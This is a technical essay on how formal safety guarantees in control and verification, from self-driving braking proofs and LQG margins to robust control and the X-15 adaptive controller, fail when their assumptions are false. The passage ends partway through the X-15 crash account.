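# What Formal Safety Guarantees Are Worth When Their Assumptions Fail

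## What a formal guarantee promises and on what conditions

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. The system may be an aircraft's autopilot, an encryption program or a neural network. The property is often about safety, such as that a car never runs into the car ahead. The assumptions are conditions the proof takes as given about the system, its surroundings, its inputs or its implementation. Engineers want proofs because tests only sample the situations a system may meet. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, a study of a proof about self-driving cars, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) explain that testing examines some representative situations, while verification covers every situation in a model of the physics.

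The model is not the road, and assumptions connect the two. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate an abstract guarantee, which is a property of a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a property of the real system in its real surroundings. They relate the two by a conditional:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

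A mathematician or a computer can settle the first condition, but the second is a factual claim that someone has to check by observing the world.

If an assumption is false, the conditional is still true, but it neither proves nor disproves the safety property. "If it rains, the street gets wet" is true on a dry day too, but the street may still be wet that day because of a burst pipe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They prove that a car keeping a computed distance never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than an assumed limit. If it brakes harder, they write, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident".

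A formal guarantee can rarely do without assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other cars, which can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it. A rule that the car must never be surrounded would prevent it from leaving the parking lot.

### How a system with a guarantee can still fail

In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) set out the logic for software that acts on the physical world. The requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification, S, is what the machine must do at its own inputs and outputs. The assertions about the environment are E. The developer has to show that R follows from E and S together.

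Jackson's example is a lift. A sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, the software then cuts the motor, and the car coasts another 8 inches. It stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. If wear lets the car coast 12 inches instead, it stops almost 4 inches too high, even though the software still meets its specification. The failure comes from a false assumption, because E no longer describes the lift.

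A similar failure occurred on 14 September 1993, when Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. To keep the ground spoilers from opening in flight, the software released them only if each main landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It allowed reverse thrust only under the load condition. In effect, the designers assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon meet these conditions. The crew had banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, so it touched down on its right gear alone, and its wheels skimmed over the water. The left gear touched down nine seconds later. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. The crew's decisions were the main cause, and the braking logic was one of the additional causes.

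A specification can also omit something that matters. A proof that a car never hits the car ahead doesn't cover pedestrians, so the car could still hit one even if every assumption is true and every step of the proof is correct.

The remaining possibility is an error in the proof or its implementation. Neural-network verifiers, for example, are programs that try to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the precision and order of the operations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that exploit this rounding and found some that contradicted a verifier's claims about a network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision and order of operations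 on the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. One could also call this a false assumption that the deployed arithmetic matches the arithmetic in the proof, depending partly on whether anyone wrote that assumption down.

In the draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) turns Jackson's scheme into four questions. Does the program satisfy its specification? Does the specification satisfy the requirements, given the stated facts about the world? Did the developers find all the relevant requirements? Did they find all the relevant facts? Proof can help with the first two, but to answer the others someone has to study the place where the system will work. In Easterbrook's example, a password lock keeps strangers out of an office but fails in a care home where residents share their passwords.

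### A braking car

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes come on 0.5 seconds after the obstacle appears, and the car then slows at a constant rate. For speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The car covers 10 m before the brakes come on. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs another 33 m, or 43 m in all. At 4 m/s² it needs another 50 m, or 60 m in all.

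Suppose an engineer assumes that a car can brake at 6 m/s² and proves that it stops in time for any obstacle that appears at least 43.3 m ahead. On a slippery road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², if an obstacle appears exactly 43.3 m ahead, the car hits it at about 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h. If the obstacle appears 70 m ahead, the car still stops in time, and nobody learns that the assumption was false.

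Gentler driving does not reveal the lost grip either. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) explains in its analysis of RSS that friction between tyre and road caps the braking force. Below that cap the road makes little difference, so a driver who slows at 2 m/s² gets the same response from both roads. The lost grip is therefore a quiet violation, meaning that an assumption fails with no visible sign until harm is near or done.

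Engineers can look for the loss, but this has drawbacks. According to *Design of tyre force excitation for tyre–road friction estimation* (2017), friction is hard to estimate in normal driving because the forces on the tyres are low, and a car can get round this by deliberately applying extra torque to one or more wheels. Koopman and colleagues suggest applying the brakes now and then. The difficulty persists in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026), which compares several estimation methods in simulation. All of them need high slip, a large difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and that of the road. The simulated car had to drive aggressively to produce it. According to the study, results would probably be worse in natural driving.

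### Three ways to state the same guarantee

The engineer could assume a single grip value and guarantee that a car braking at 6 m/s² stops within 43 m. This allows a short gap, but the guarantee no longer applies if the car loses any grip.

A guarantee that covers every level of grip at or above a minimum is more robust. A car that can brake at 4 m/s² or better always stops within 60 m, so a drop from 6 to 4 m/s² does not make it less safe. In exchange, the car must leave 17 m more empty road than it needs whenever it can brake at 6 m/s². The difference of 2 m/s² is a margin, the size of the error that a system can tolerate before it loses the guaranteed property. Below the minimum, this guarantee no longer holds either.

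The engineer could also keep the grip as a variable and prove a formula: for any deceleration a, the car stops within 10 + 200/a metres. That gives 77 m at 3 m/s², 110 m at 2 m/s² and 210 m at 1 m/s². The guarantee now holds at any level of grip, and a reader can see how quickly a loss of grip becomes dangerous. But the car still needs an estimate of the grip, or a lower bound on it, to choose a gap, and the formula doesn't help it detect when that value is too high.

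How much a safety guarantee restricts normal operation depends on how bad its worst case is. Koopman and colleagues calculated following distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second, over a range of braking abilities. The distance was 1.4 m when the rear car had excellent braking and the front car very poor braking, and 727 m when the rear car was on ice and the front car had the best grip. No one would accept a gap of 727 m on a dry summer road. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow ranges, each with its own proof, and letting the car switch between them. The uncertainty is then confined to whether the car has picked the right range.

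A formula can also depend on an unstated assumption. The RSS distance is roughly the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car holds its speed during a half-second reaction time and then brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car needs 35 m to stop and the front car 50 m, so the formula allows a gap of zero. But the front car slows first, and the rear car gains a metre on it before their speeds match, so they collide if they start less than a metre apart. Koopman and colleagues found this class of mid-braking collisions and extended the formula to cover it. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, but the stated result omits this condition. Strauss and Mitsch proved a version of RSS with a computer theorem prover, leaving the braking rates as symbols, and they list the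 condition among their preconditions.

### Feedback, stability and margins

Control engineers, who design systems that steer machines, have standard terms for tolerable error. The controller is the device or program that chooses an action, and the plant is the physical system it acts on, such as an aircraft or the car above. In a feedback system, the controller measures the plant's behavior, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. Cruise control does this with a car's speed.

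Gain is the factor by which a component or a whole loop enlarges or shrinks a signal. Phase lag is how far an oscillation leaving a component trails the one entering it, measured as an angle, with a full cycle equal to 360°. Computation, slow sensors and slow actuators all add lag. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* defines a system as stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output.

Too much gain or lag can make feedback unstable. The controller normally pushes against an error. If the signal is delayed by half a cycle on its way round the loop, a lag of 180°, the push arrives after the error has changed direction and adds to it. In a simple loop, the oscillation then dies away if each trip round the loop makes it smaller, but grows until something saturates or breaks if each trip makes it larger.

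In *Discrete Feedback Systems 1*, Gáspár, Szabó and Bokor (2019) define the classical gain margin as the change in gain that brings a loop to the edge of stability, and the classical phase margin as the additional lag that does so. If a loop returns 0.4 of an oscillation at the frequency where the lag is 180°, its gain can rise by a factor of 2.5 before the loop reaches that edge. The textbook *Process Control* recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60°. The course notes *stability margins* give an example with a phase margin of 45° at 0.8 radians per second. One cycle at that frequency lasts just under eight seconds, so about one extra second of delay uses up the margin.

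Engineers use these margins because, according to the course notes *Gain and Phase margins*, nobody in practice knows the plant's mathematical description perfectly. The margins resemble the braking guarantee with a floor in that the loop stays stable for every error up to a limit. But each margin measures error in either gain or lag while assuming the other has no error, and real faults often change both. Robust control therefore uses an uncertainty class, an explicit set of ways the real plant may differ from the designer's model.

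### Safety cases

Showing that a car is safe to sell takes more than a proof about its stopping distance. Someone must also argue that the tyres grip, that the sensors detect obstacles and that stopping in time is the right property to prove. A safety case combines the proof with these arguments. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence procedure, uses the definition in a British defence standard: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". For the car, the proof would support one claim, and tyre tests, maintenance rules and a speed limit in freezing weather would support the assumption about grip. A defeater is a specific reason why one of the claims might be false, such as oil on the road.

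### What engineers assume

Li and colleagues studied which assumptions engineers make in work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. They chose 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which covers checks and recovery during operation. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in these papers.

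The researchers first marked every passage that stated or implied an assumption, along with the guarantee it supported and any stated consequence of its failure. They developed labels from these passages, merging and splitting the labels until new papers fitted, and arrived at 14 kinds of assumption in four groups. A second person labelled 10 to 20 per cent of the material as a check. One assumption could have several labels, so the shares below are out of 637 labels. The last column applies the groups to the braking car.

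| Group | Share of labels | Kinds of assumption | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | System abstraction; model validity; neural regularity (limits on how a network's output varies); neural architecture | The car slows at a constant rate |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Environment and other agents; human behaviour; faults and tampering; outside tools and prior data, such as simulators and risk maps | The obstacle stays still |
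| Physical | 18.7% | Physical dynamics; limits of actuators; starting states; timing | The tyres allow 6 m/s² and the brakes respond within 0.5 s |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing; perception | The car detects the obstacle and measures its own speed correctly |

System abstraction, meaning properties of the chosen mathematical description, accounts for 35.5 per cent of the labels. Li and colleagues warn that this label may include assumptions that belong under others. Their sample also excluded papers without obvious guarantees and papers on security, real-time scheduling or interaction with people, so the shares cover only part of the research literature and may not match engineering practice.

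The small share for sensing and perception is the more troubling figure. A correct stopping distance doesn't help a car that fails to detect an obstacle, yet perception assumptions had a smaller share among safety guarantees than among guarantees of performance or feasibility. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits and academic writing habits may explain some of the omissions. They ask researchers to state bounds on sensor noise, delay and missed detections, and to report how each guarantee changes as those bounds loosen.

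## From optimal control without margins to robust control

Optimal control computes a controller from a model of the plant and a numerical objective. Aerospace engineers developed it in the 1950s to plot rocket trajectories, as Recht recounts in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026). The guarantees of optimal control hold for the plant in the model. In 1978 a two-page paper showed that an arbitrarily small modelling error can make an optimal controller unstable. Control engineers responded by specifying which modelling errors a design must tolerate, an approach that became robust control.

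### The linear-quadratic regulator

A designer first describes the plant by its state, the list of numbers that determines how it will move next. For a pendulum these are its angle and its angular speed. The designer then writes a nominal model, the single mathematical description on which the design rests:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the state and u is the controller's command. The matrix A describes how the plant moves by itself, and B describes the effect of the command. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises the cost

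J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The first term penalises deviations from the target and the second penalises effort. The designer chooses the weights Q and R. The solution is the rule u = −Kx, which multiplies each state by a constant and adds the results. *A Note on Time-Varying Gain in LQR-Design and Kalman-Filtering* (Lohmann, 2025) describes LQR as an established standard.

LQR also comes with generous margins, whatever the plant. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, derive them from an inequality that the engineer Rudolf Kalman proved. Let the complex number L(jω) describe what one trip round the loop does to an oscillation of frequency ω, so that its length is the gain and its angle is the phase. The edge of stability, a gain of 1 with a lag of 180°, is then the point L = −1. For an LQR loop with one command, Kalman's inequality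 is

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

In other words, L never comes closer than 1 to the dangerous point −1.

Both margins follow from the fact that L is never less than 1 away from −1. Suppose the real gain is a times the nominal gain. The loop reaches the edge of instability only if aL = −1, or L = −1/a. For every a above one half, that point is less than 1 away from −1, so L cannot be there. The gain can therefore fall by half (6 decibels, or dB) or rise without limit. An extra lag φ brings the loop to the edge only if L is at a distance 2 sin(φ/2) from −1. This distance is less than 1 for any φ below 60°, so the phase margin is at least 60°.

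These margins are guaranteed only if the controller has an exact measurement of every state. If the plant takes several commands, R must also be diagonal, meaning that the cost function contains no products of different commands. Lehtomaki and colleagues constructed a regulator with two commands and a non-diagonal R whose gain margin could be made arbitrarily small.

The lower limit of one half can matter too, because an actuator's effective gain falls when it saturates. A saturated actuator is at its limit and cannot respond to a larger command. Their work grew out of a study for the depth-keeping controller of the Trident submarine, in which the loop became unstable when one of its two actuators saturated.

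### Adding a Kalman filter

Few machines have a sensor for every state. A Kalman filter estimates the unmeasured states. It runs a copy of the nominal model alongside the plant, gives both the same command and compares the predicted measurement with the real one. It then corrects its estimate by a constant multiple of the difference. That multiple is small if the sensor is noisy and large if the disturbances to the plant are strong. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, no other estimate has a smaller mean squared error.

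The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller feeds this estimate into the LQR rule as if it were the true state. A designer can compute the estimator and the LQR rule separately, and the combination is still optimal and stable for the nominal model. The lecture notes of MIT's *16.31 Feedback Control Systems* (2010) call this great news, since "the entire process is fast and automated".

In practice the results were worse. In an *Editorial* on the history of stability margins, Safonov and Fan (1997) describe a classified mid-1970s study of an LQG controller for the Trident submarine. In simulations of moderately rough seas, the submarine surfaced unexpectedly. A study of the F-8C Crusader fighter also had disappointing results and recommended modifying the theoretical design with common sense. Safonov and Fan attribute both failures to a lack of attention to margins when several loops act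 together.

Modelling habits made this easier to miss. Any linear model is a good approximation only for a certain range of inputs. Lehtomaki and colleagues complain that designers rarely state this range, and remark that systems theory has no "truth in modeling" law.

### Doyle's counterexample

It was still possible that LQG controllers had some guaranteed margin, even if it was smaller than that of LQR. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question with an abstract of three words: "There are none." He used a plant with two states:

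dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The only measurement is y. The random disturbance w has intensity σ, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. Without control, the states grow exponentially. The cost is the integral of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on deviations relative to control effort.

The optimal controller for this plant is short enough to write down. Let x̂₁ and x̂₂ be the filter's estimates. The command is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter adds the correction d(y − x̂₁) to the rate of change of each estimate, where

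f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now suppose that the actuator is a little stronger or weaker than in the model, so that the plant receives mu instead of u. The filter's copy of the model still has m = 1. Every motion of the loop is a combination of terms of the form eˢᵗ, where s solves a polynomial equation of degree four. The motions die away only if every solution has a negative real part, and for this all the coefficients must be positive. The error m affects two of them:

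d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df (the coefficient of s)

1 + (1 − m)df (the constant term)

Take q = σ = 60. The square roots are then 8, so f = d = 10, the coefficient of s is 16 + 200(m − 1), and the constant term is 1 − 100(m − 1). The constant term is negative when m exceeds 1.01, so a gain error of just over 1 per cent destabilises a design that is optimal for the assumed model. At m = 1.02, with time measured in seconds, a small deviation doubles about every 16 seconds. The design is also unstable if m falls below 0.92, because the coefficient of s is then negative.

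These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and testing the whole polynomial narrows the stable range of 0.92 to 1.01 slightly, to about 0.93 to 1.01. If sensors measured both states, the regulator with the same f = 10 would be stable for every m above 0.2. Replacing those measurements with estimates removes almost all of this tolerance, even though the filter is optimal for the nominal model.

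Raising q and σ increases f and d, so the tolerable gain increase, 1/(df), shrinks towards zero. Doyle points out that engineers had often regarded these adjustments as ways to make a loop less sensitive. Lowering q and σ helps only a little, because f and d always stay above 4. The LQG controller for this plant therefore cannot tolerate a gain increase of 6.25 per cent, whatever the weights. Doyle adds that similar examples exist for plants that are stable without control.

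The theorem that LQG is optimal still holds, since it assumes an exact model and therefore m = 1. A designer who checked could have found the danger, because the calculation needs only the nominal model and the controller. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design, as earlier engineers did.

He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. This idea developed into loop transfer recovery, in which the designer assumes much stronger disturbances at the actuator than really occur. The filter then relies more on measurements and less on the model. Its estimates are worse for the real noise, but for many plants the loop regains most of the LQR margins.

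Recht calls the LQR gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" for this reason. That is a fair warning against quoting them for a controller with a filter, but the margins are real for a machine that measures every state.

A better model would also help, but may require a lot of data. If an engineer estimates a gain from independent test runs, the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it from 10 to 1 per cent takes about 100 times as many. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied how much data a learning algorithm needs to find a good controller for an unknown plant. They proved a lower bound on how much the learned controller's cost exceeds the optimal controller's, for the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the one being studied. The bound is high if the cost is sensitive to the plant's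 parameters and the data contain little information about them. It holds for any algorithm that turns recorded runs into a fixed linear controller that stabilises the plant. They applied the bound to variants of Doyle's example and other classical fragile plants, and identified when fragility makes a good controller hard to learn. They recommend focusing experiments on the parameters that matter most for control, and designing the plant itself to be easier to control.

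### Stating the errors a design must survive

LQG includes a description of random disturbances but none of errors in the model. Robust control adds one. A common form is multiplicative uncertainty, in which the real plant P is

P = P₀(1 + WΔ)

P₀ is the nominal model. Δ can be any stable system whose gain is at most 1 at every frequency. The weight W sets how large the relative error may be at each frequency. If |W| is 0.2 at some frequency, the model may be wrong by up to 20 per cent there. The uncertainty class is the set of all plants of this form. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, explain that models are usually accurate for slow motions and worse for fast ones, so |W| normally grows with frequency.

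A short calculation shows which loops stay stable for the whole class. Let L₀ be the nominal loop and T = L₀/(1 + L₀) its response from target to output. With the real plant, the loop is at the edge of stability if

1 + L₀(1 + WΔ) = 0

Dividing by 1 + L₀ gives 1 + TWΔ = 0. Because the size of Δ is at most 1, this equation has no solution if

|T(jω)W(jω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

This is the small-gain condition. If it holds and the nominal loop is stable, the loop is stable with every plant in the class. If it fails at some frequency, the class contains a plant that makes the loop unstable. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) explains that the small-gain methods of the 1960s established only the first of these results. The second let engineers tell whether a failed test came from a weak method or from a destabilizing plant in their class.

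Because Δ is stable, the class still excludes any plant with an unstable motion that is missing from the nominal model. Dahleh and colleagues state this as an assumption about how carefully engineers model the plant.

Their notes give the example of a motor that turns a flexible beam. The nominal model treats the beam as rigid. One controller looks excellent on this model, settling within a fraction of a second, but works poorly in practice because its fast commands bend the beam. The bending is an example of unmodelled dynamics, which are real behaviours of a system, usually fast, that its model leaves out. Dahleh and colleagues then define a class that includes the bending. The controller violates the small-gain condition for this class between 3 and 70 radians per second, so an engineer could have rejected it without testing it on a beam, but only after deciding to include bending in the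 class.

They replace it with a controller that meets the condition but responds 1,000 times more slowly, taking minutes to settle. Slowing the original controller by a factor of only 100 would also meet the condition.

### A loop with an unknown delay

We can compare a certificate with the truth in a smaller example, a loop whose output changes at a rate proportional to the error. Here L₀ = k/s, an integrator, with k = 10 rad/s. Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly, falling by almost two thirds every 0.1 seconds. The real loop also has a delay τ from its sensors and computer, and the designer does not know how long it is.

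A delay multiplies an oscillation of frequency ω by e^(−jωτ). The relative error in the model is therefore e^(−jωτ) − 1. Its size is 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, which is never larger than ωτ, so the designer can choose |W| = ωτ. Here T = k/(jω + k), and

|TW| = kωτ/√(ω² + k²)

This expression rises towards kτ as the frequency grows, so it stays below 1 at every frequency if kτ is at most 1. The condition therefore certifies delays up to 0.10 s.

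The true limit on the delay is about 0.157 s. The gain falls to 1 at 10 rad/s, where the integrator already lags by 90°. A delay can add another 90°, or π/2 radians, before the total lag reaches 180°, so the limit is (π/2)/10 s. With any longer delay, the loop oscillates with growing amplitude.

| Delay | Small-gain condition with \|W\| = ωτ | Real loop |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 s | Certifies the loop | Stable |
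| 0.10 to 0.157 s | Gives no certificate | Stable |
| Above 0.157 s | Gives no certificate | Unstable |

Engineers call the gap in the middle row conservatism. It appears because the class includes errors that cannot occur. Part of it comes from the weight ωτ, which grows without limit, while the error from a delay never exceeds 2. A weight that matches the true error exactly raises the certified delay to about 0.148 s.

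The remainder comes from using only the size of the error and ignoring its phase. The class with |W| = ωτ also contains the factor 1 − τs, which differs from 1 by exactly this size but isn't a delay. With this factor, the loop becomes unstable once τ exceeds 0.10 s. A designer who knows only the size of the error therefore cannot safely accept a τ above 0.10 s, while one who knows that the error is a pure delay can rely on the direct calculation.

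Conservatism reduces performance, but choosing too small a class of errors can compromise safety. To certify a delay of 0.157 s with the simple weight, the designer would have to reduce k from 10 to about 6.4 rad/s, which makes the loop more than a third slower. The certificate would then also cover every other stable error of the same size, including ones that nobody thought of.

### H-infinity design

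Engineers can use the small-gain condition to design a controller as well as to check a finished one. In H-infinity design, a computer searches for the controller with the lowest peak value of |TW| over all frequencies. This peak is called the H-infinity norm of TW. LQG instead minimises an average over random disturbances, so an LQG controller can have a high peak at one frequency if the average is low.

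Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, dates the field to George Zames's 1979 conference paper. He recommends mixed-sensitivity design, which limits T together with the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L), a measure of how much of a disturbance reaches the output. Because S + T = 1, a designer cannot make both small at the same frequency. Designers usually make S small at low frequencies, where the model is good, and T small at high frequencies, where it is not.

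By Doyle's account, the first general solution, in 1984, needed heavy computation and produced complicated controllers. By the end of the decade, he and several colleagues had found much simpler formulas that resembled those of LQG. "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything," he writes. Performance suffers because the approach treats noise as if an adversary had concentrated it at the worst frequency, while real noise is usually spread over many frequencies.

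### Several loops at once

Most machines have several feedback loops that affect one another. Lehtomaki and colleagues quote US military specifications for flight control, under which engineers varied the gain and phase in one feedback path while holding the others at their nominal values. This test misses ordinary errors that affect several paths at once, such as when a change in airspeed alters the effect of all the control surfaces together.

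They give an example with two strongly coupled loops. Each loop can tolerate any increase in gain if the other is exact. But the pair reaches the edge of stability if 8 per cent of the signal in one channel leaks into the other with the wrong sign, and testing each loop separately doesn't reveal this.

In response, Doyle and Michael Safonov developed measures of margin for many errors at once. Doyle's version is the structured singular value, written μ. The uncertainty Δ is now a matrix, and the designer states which entries can be non-zero. If the entries off the diagonal are zero, each channel can have an error of its own but no signal leaks between channels. For a given structure,

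μ = 1/(size of the smallest allowed Δ that brings the loop to the edge of stability)

A large μ therefore means a small margin. The margin depends heavily on the assumed structure of the errors. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives an example that tolerates errors up to 2 if all channels have the same gain error, but only up to 0.004 if signals can leak arbitrarily between channels. Such a large difference is possible when one channel affects another with a gain of 250, because a leak of 0.004 in the opposite direction then completes a hidden loop with a gain of 1. The designer has to decide from knowledge of the machine whether to allow for such leaks, and that decision changes the margin by a factor of 500.

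Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, according to *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (2022), so no known method is fast for every large problem. Engineers compute upper and lower bounds instead. NASA training slides convert these bounds into a range for the margin. Only the lower end is a guarantee, because the true margin may be anywhere in the range.

A margin can also be discontinuous in the data that define the problem. Barmish and colleagues constructed an example in which a very small change in those data can make the margin jump. An engineer who reports a margin for one set of data should therefore check nearby sets too.

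### Errors in the controller

These methods protect against errors in the plant model, but they usually assume the controller is implemented exactly. A real controller has rounded coefficients or electronic components that differ slightly from their labeled values. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, examined published controllers designed with the main optimal and robust methods, including H-infinity and μ. They reported that vanishingly small changes in the coefficients could make the loop unstable, and that such controllers usually also had very poor gain and phase margins.

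Their first example came from a textbook. The plant is (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2), which is unstable and hard to control. The designer wanted the controller that tolerates the largest increase in gain, and found one that tolerates a factor of 3.5. But the loop becomes unstable if the gain falls by only 0.08 per cent. The designer had specified only tolerance for gain increases, and maximising it left the loop with almost no tolerance for decreases.

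A year later, the journal published Pertti Mäkilä's *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998). Mäkilä argued that engineers already knew about the problem and that the examples were badly chosen. He also argued that either a better optimisation criterion or a different implementation of the same controller would remove the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya disputed all four points in a response printed with his comments.

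Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited* (2007), recalculated the examples and found an error of method in the most dramatic one, a controller for an electromagnetic suspension. Keel and Bhattacharyya had concluded that its coefficients could change by only about 0.00000000000015 per cent. They had treated all the coefficients as one vector and divided the smallest destabilizing change by the vector's length. The largest coefficient is about 8 × 10¹⁷, so almost any change is tiny by comparison. The destabilizing change was concentrated in a single coefficient of about 1,468, which had to shift by 80 per cent. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the loop tolerated 6.58 per cent.

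The thesis *The robustness of H-infinity control* found a similar pattern with a simple robot arm. The original measure predicted that the controller was fragile, but the predicted failure would occur only if some coefficients changed by more than 1,000 per cent.

The textbook example survives the recalculation better. Moreira and Basilio compared several controllers for the same plant:

| Controller | Stable range of gain | Phase margin | Tolerated change in every coefficient |
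|---|---|---|---|
| Published design, for the largest gain increase | 0.9992 to 3.5 | 0.17° | 0.038% |
| Simple controller that Keel and Bhattacharyya chose for comparison | 0.79 to 1.25 | 9.9° | 11.2% |
| H-infinity design, for the greatest distance from −1 | 0.75 to 1.50 | 19.2° | 14.2% |
| H-infinity design, for additive errors in the plant | 0.75 to 1.17 | 10.2° | 7.7% |

The published design's tolerance is about 1,800 times what Keel and Bhattacharyya calculated, but the design is still very fragile by the corrected measure. An ordinary computer stores numbers far more precisely than 0.038 per cent, but electronic components often vary by 1 per cent. In any case, no real plant's gain is known to within 0.08 per cent, so a routine check of both gain margins would have ruled the design out.

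The evidence supports Mäkilä's claim that a better criterion fixes this example. H-infinity design produces the best controller in the table when the designer asks for distance from −1, which protects against errors in gain and phase in both directions. But Keel and Bhattacharyya were right that calling a controller "optimal" and "robust" is not enough to recommend it, because both words refer only to what the designer chose to include.

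In his 1996 retrospective, Doyle, who published the counterexample, writes that the LQR margins had no practical value and that "the whole notion of guaranteed margins is a bit silly". He is criticizing the promise that a design method will give good margins for every plant. A small-gain certificate is narrower and covers only one controller, one nominal model and a stated class of errors.

Doyle returned to the subject in slides for a workshop, *40 years of robust control* (2014). He writes that no method can guarantee margins in general, because the achievable margin depends on the plant, and some unstable plants allow only a small one under any controller. LQG "can be gratuitously fragile", though adjustments such as loop transfer recovery help. He also writes that H-infinity design and μ were not a panacea, though they had seemed to be at the time.

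## Adaptive control: the X-15 crash and stability proofs with unrealistic assumptions

A robust controller keeps the same gains for every plant in its uncertainty class, so a wide class makes it cautious even when the plant is behaving well. An adaptive controller changes its gains while it runs, using a second feedback loop to reduce the difference between the plant's behaviour and the behaviour the designer wants. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several families of adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs relied on an assumption about fast dynamics that no engineer can know to be true of a real machine. The best-known accident involving adaptive control, the X-15 crash, happened before these proofs, and the aircraft's controller had no stability proof.

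### How the MH-96 set its gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber carried it to 45,000 feet (13.7 km) and released it, and pilots took it as high as 354,200 feet (108 km). At that height the tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, so small rockets helped turn the aircraft. A few minutes later the same surfaces were moving through much denser air at several times the speed of sound. A control gain that suits the thin air is far too high for the denser air.

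Two of the three X-15s had a conventional control system whose gains the pilot selected. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's adaptive system, the MH-96. It multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates of rotation by a gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the control system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep this self-sustaining oscillation, called a limit cycle, below a preset size. The method did not need measurements of the air or an accurate model of the aerodynamics.

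The gain changer did need to detect the oscillation, because it raised the gain when it found none. NASA describes two flights on which large signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose above the safe value. The actuators then reached their maximum speed, after which the oscillation sustained itself. The X-15 used the same pair of tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so the pitch oscillation briefly left the pilot without roll control.

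Pilots nevertheless liked the system, especially during re-entry, when it damped unwanted motion earlier than the conventional system did. But NASA reports that pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for the failures.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 that day with a full schedule of experiments, including a moving probe in the right wingtip pod. According to NASA (2015), the probe had worked on earlier X-15 flights at lower altitudes, and engineers assumed it would be safe at any altitude. They did not know that its off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage part, which produced electric arcs in thin air.

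Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet (27 km), the arcing began to disturb the X-15's electrical system and continued for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments. While rocking the wings for an experiment, he banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. The aircraft climbed to 266,000 feet (81 km), and as it descended it turned sideways to its direction of travel. At 10:34:01 Adams said he was in a spin.

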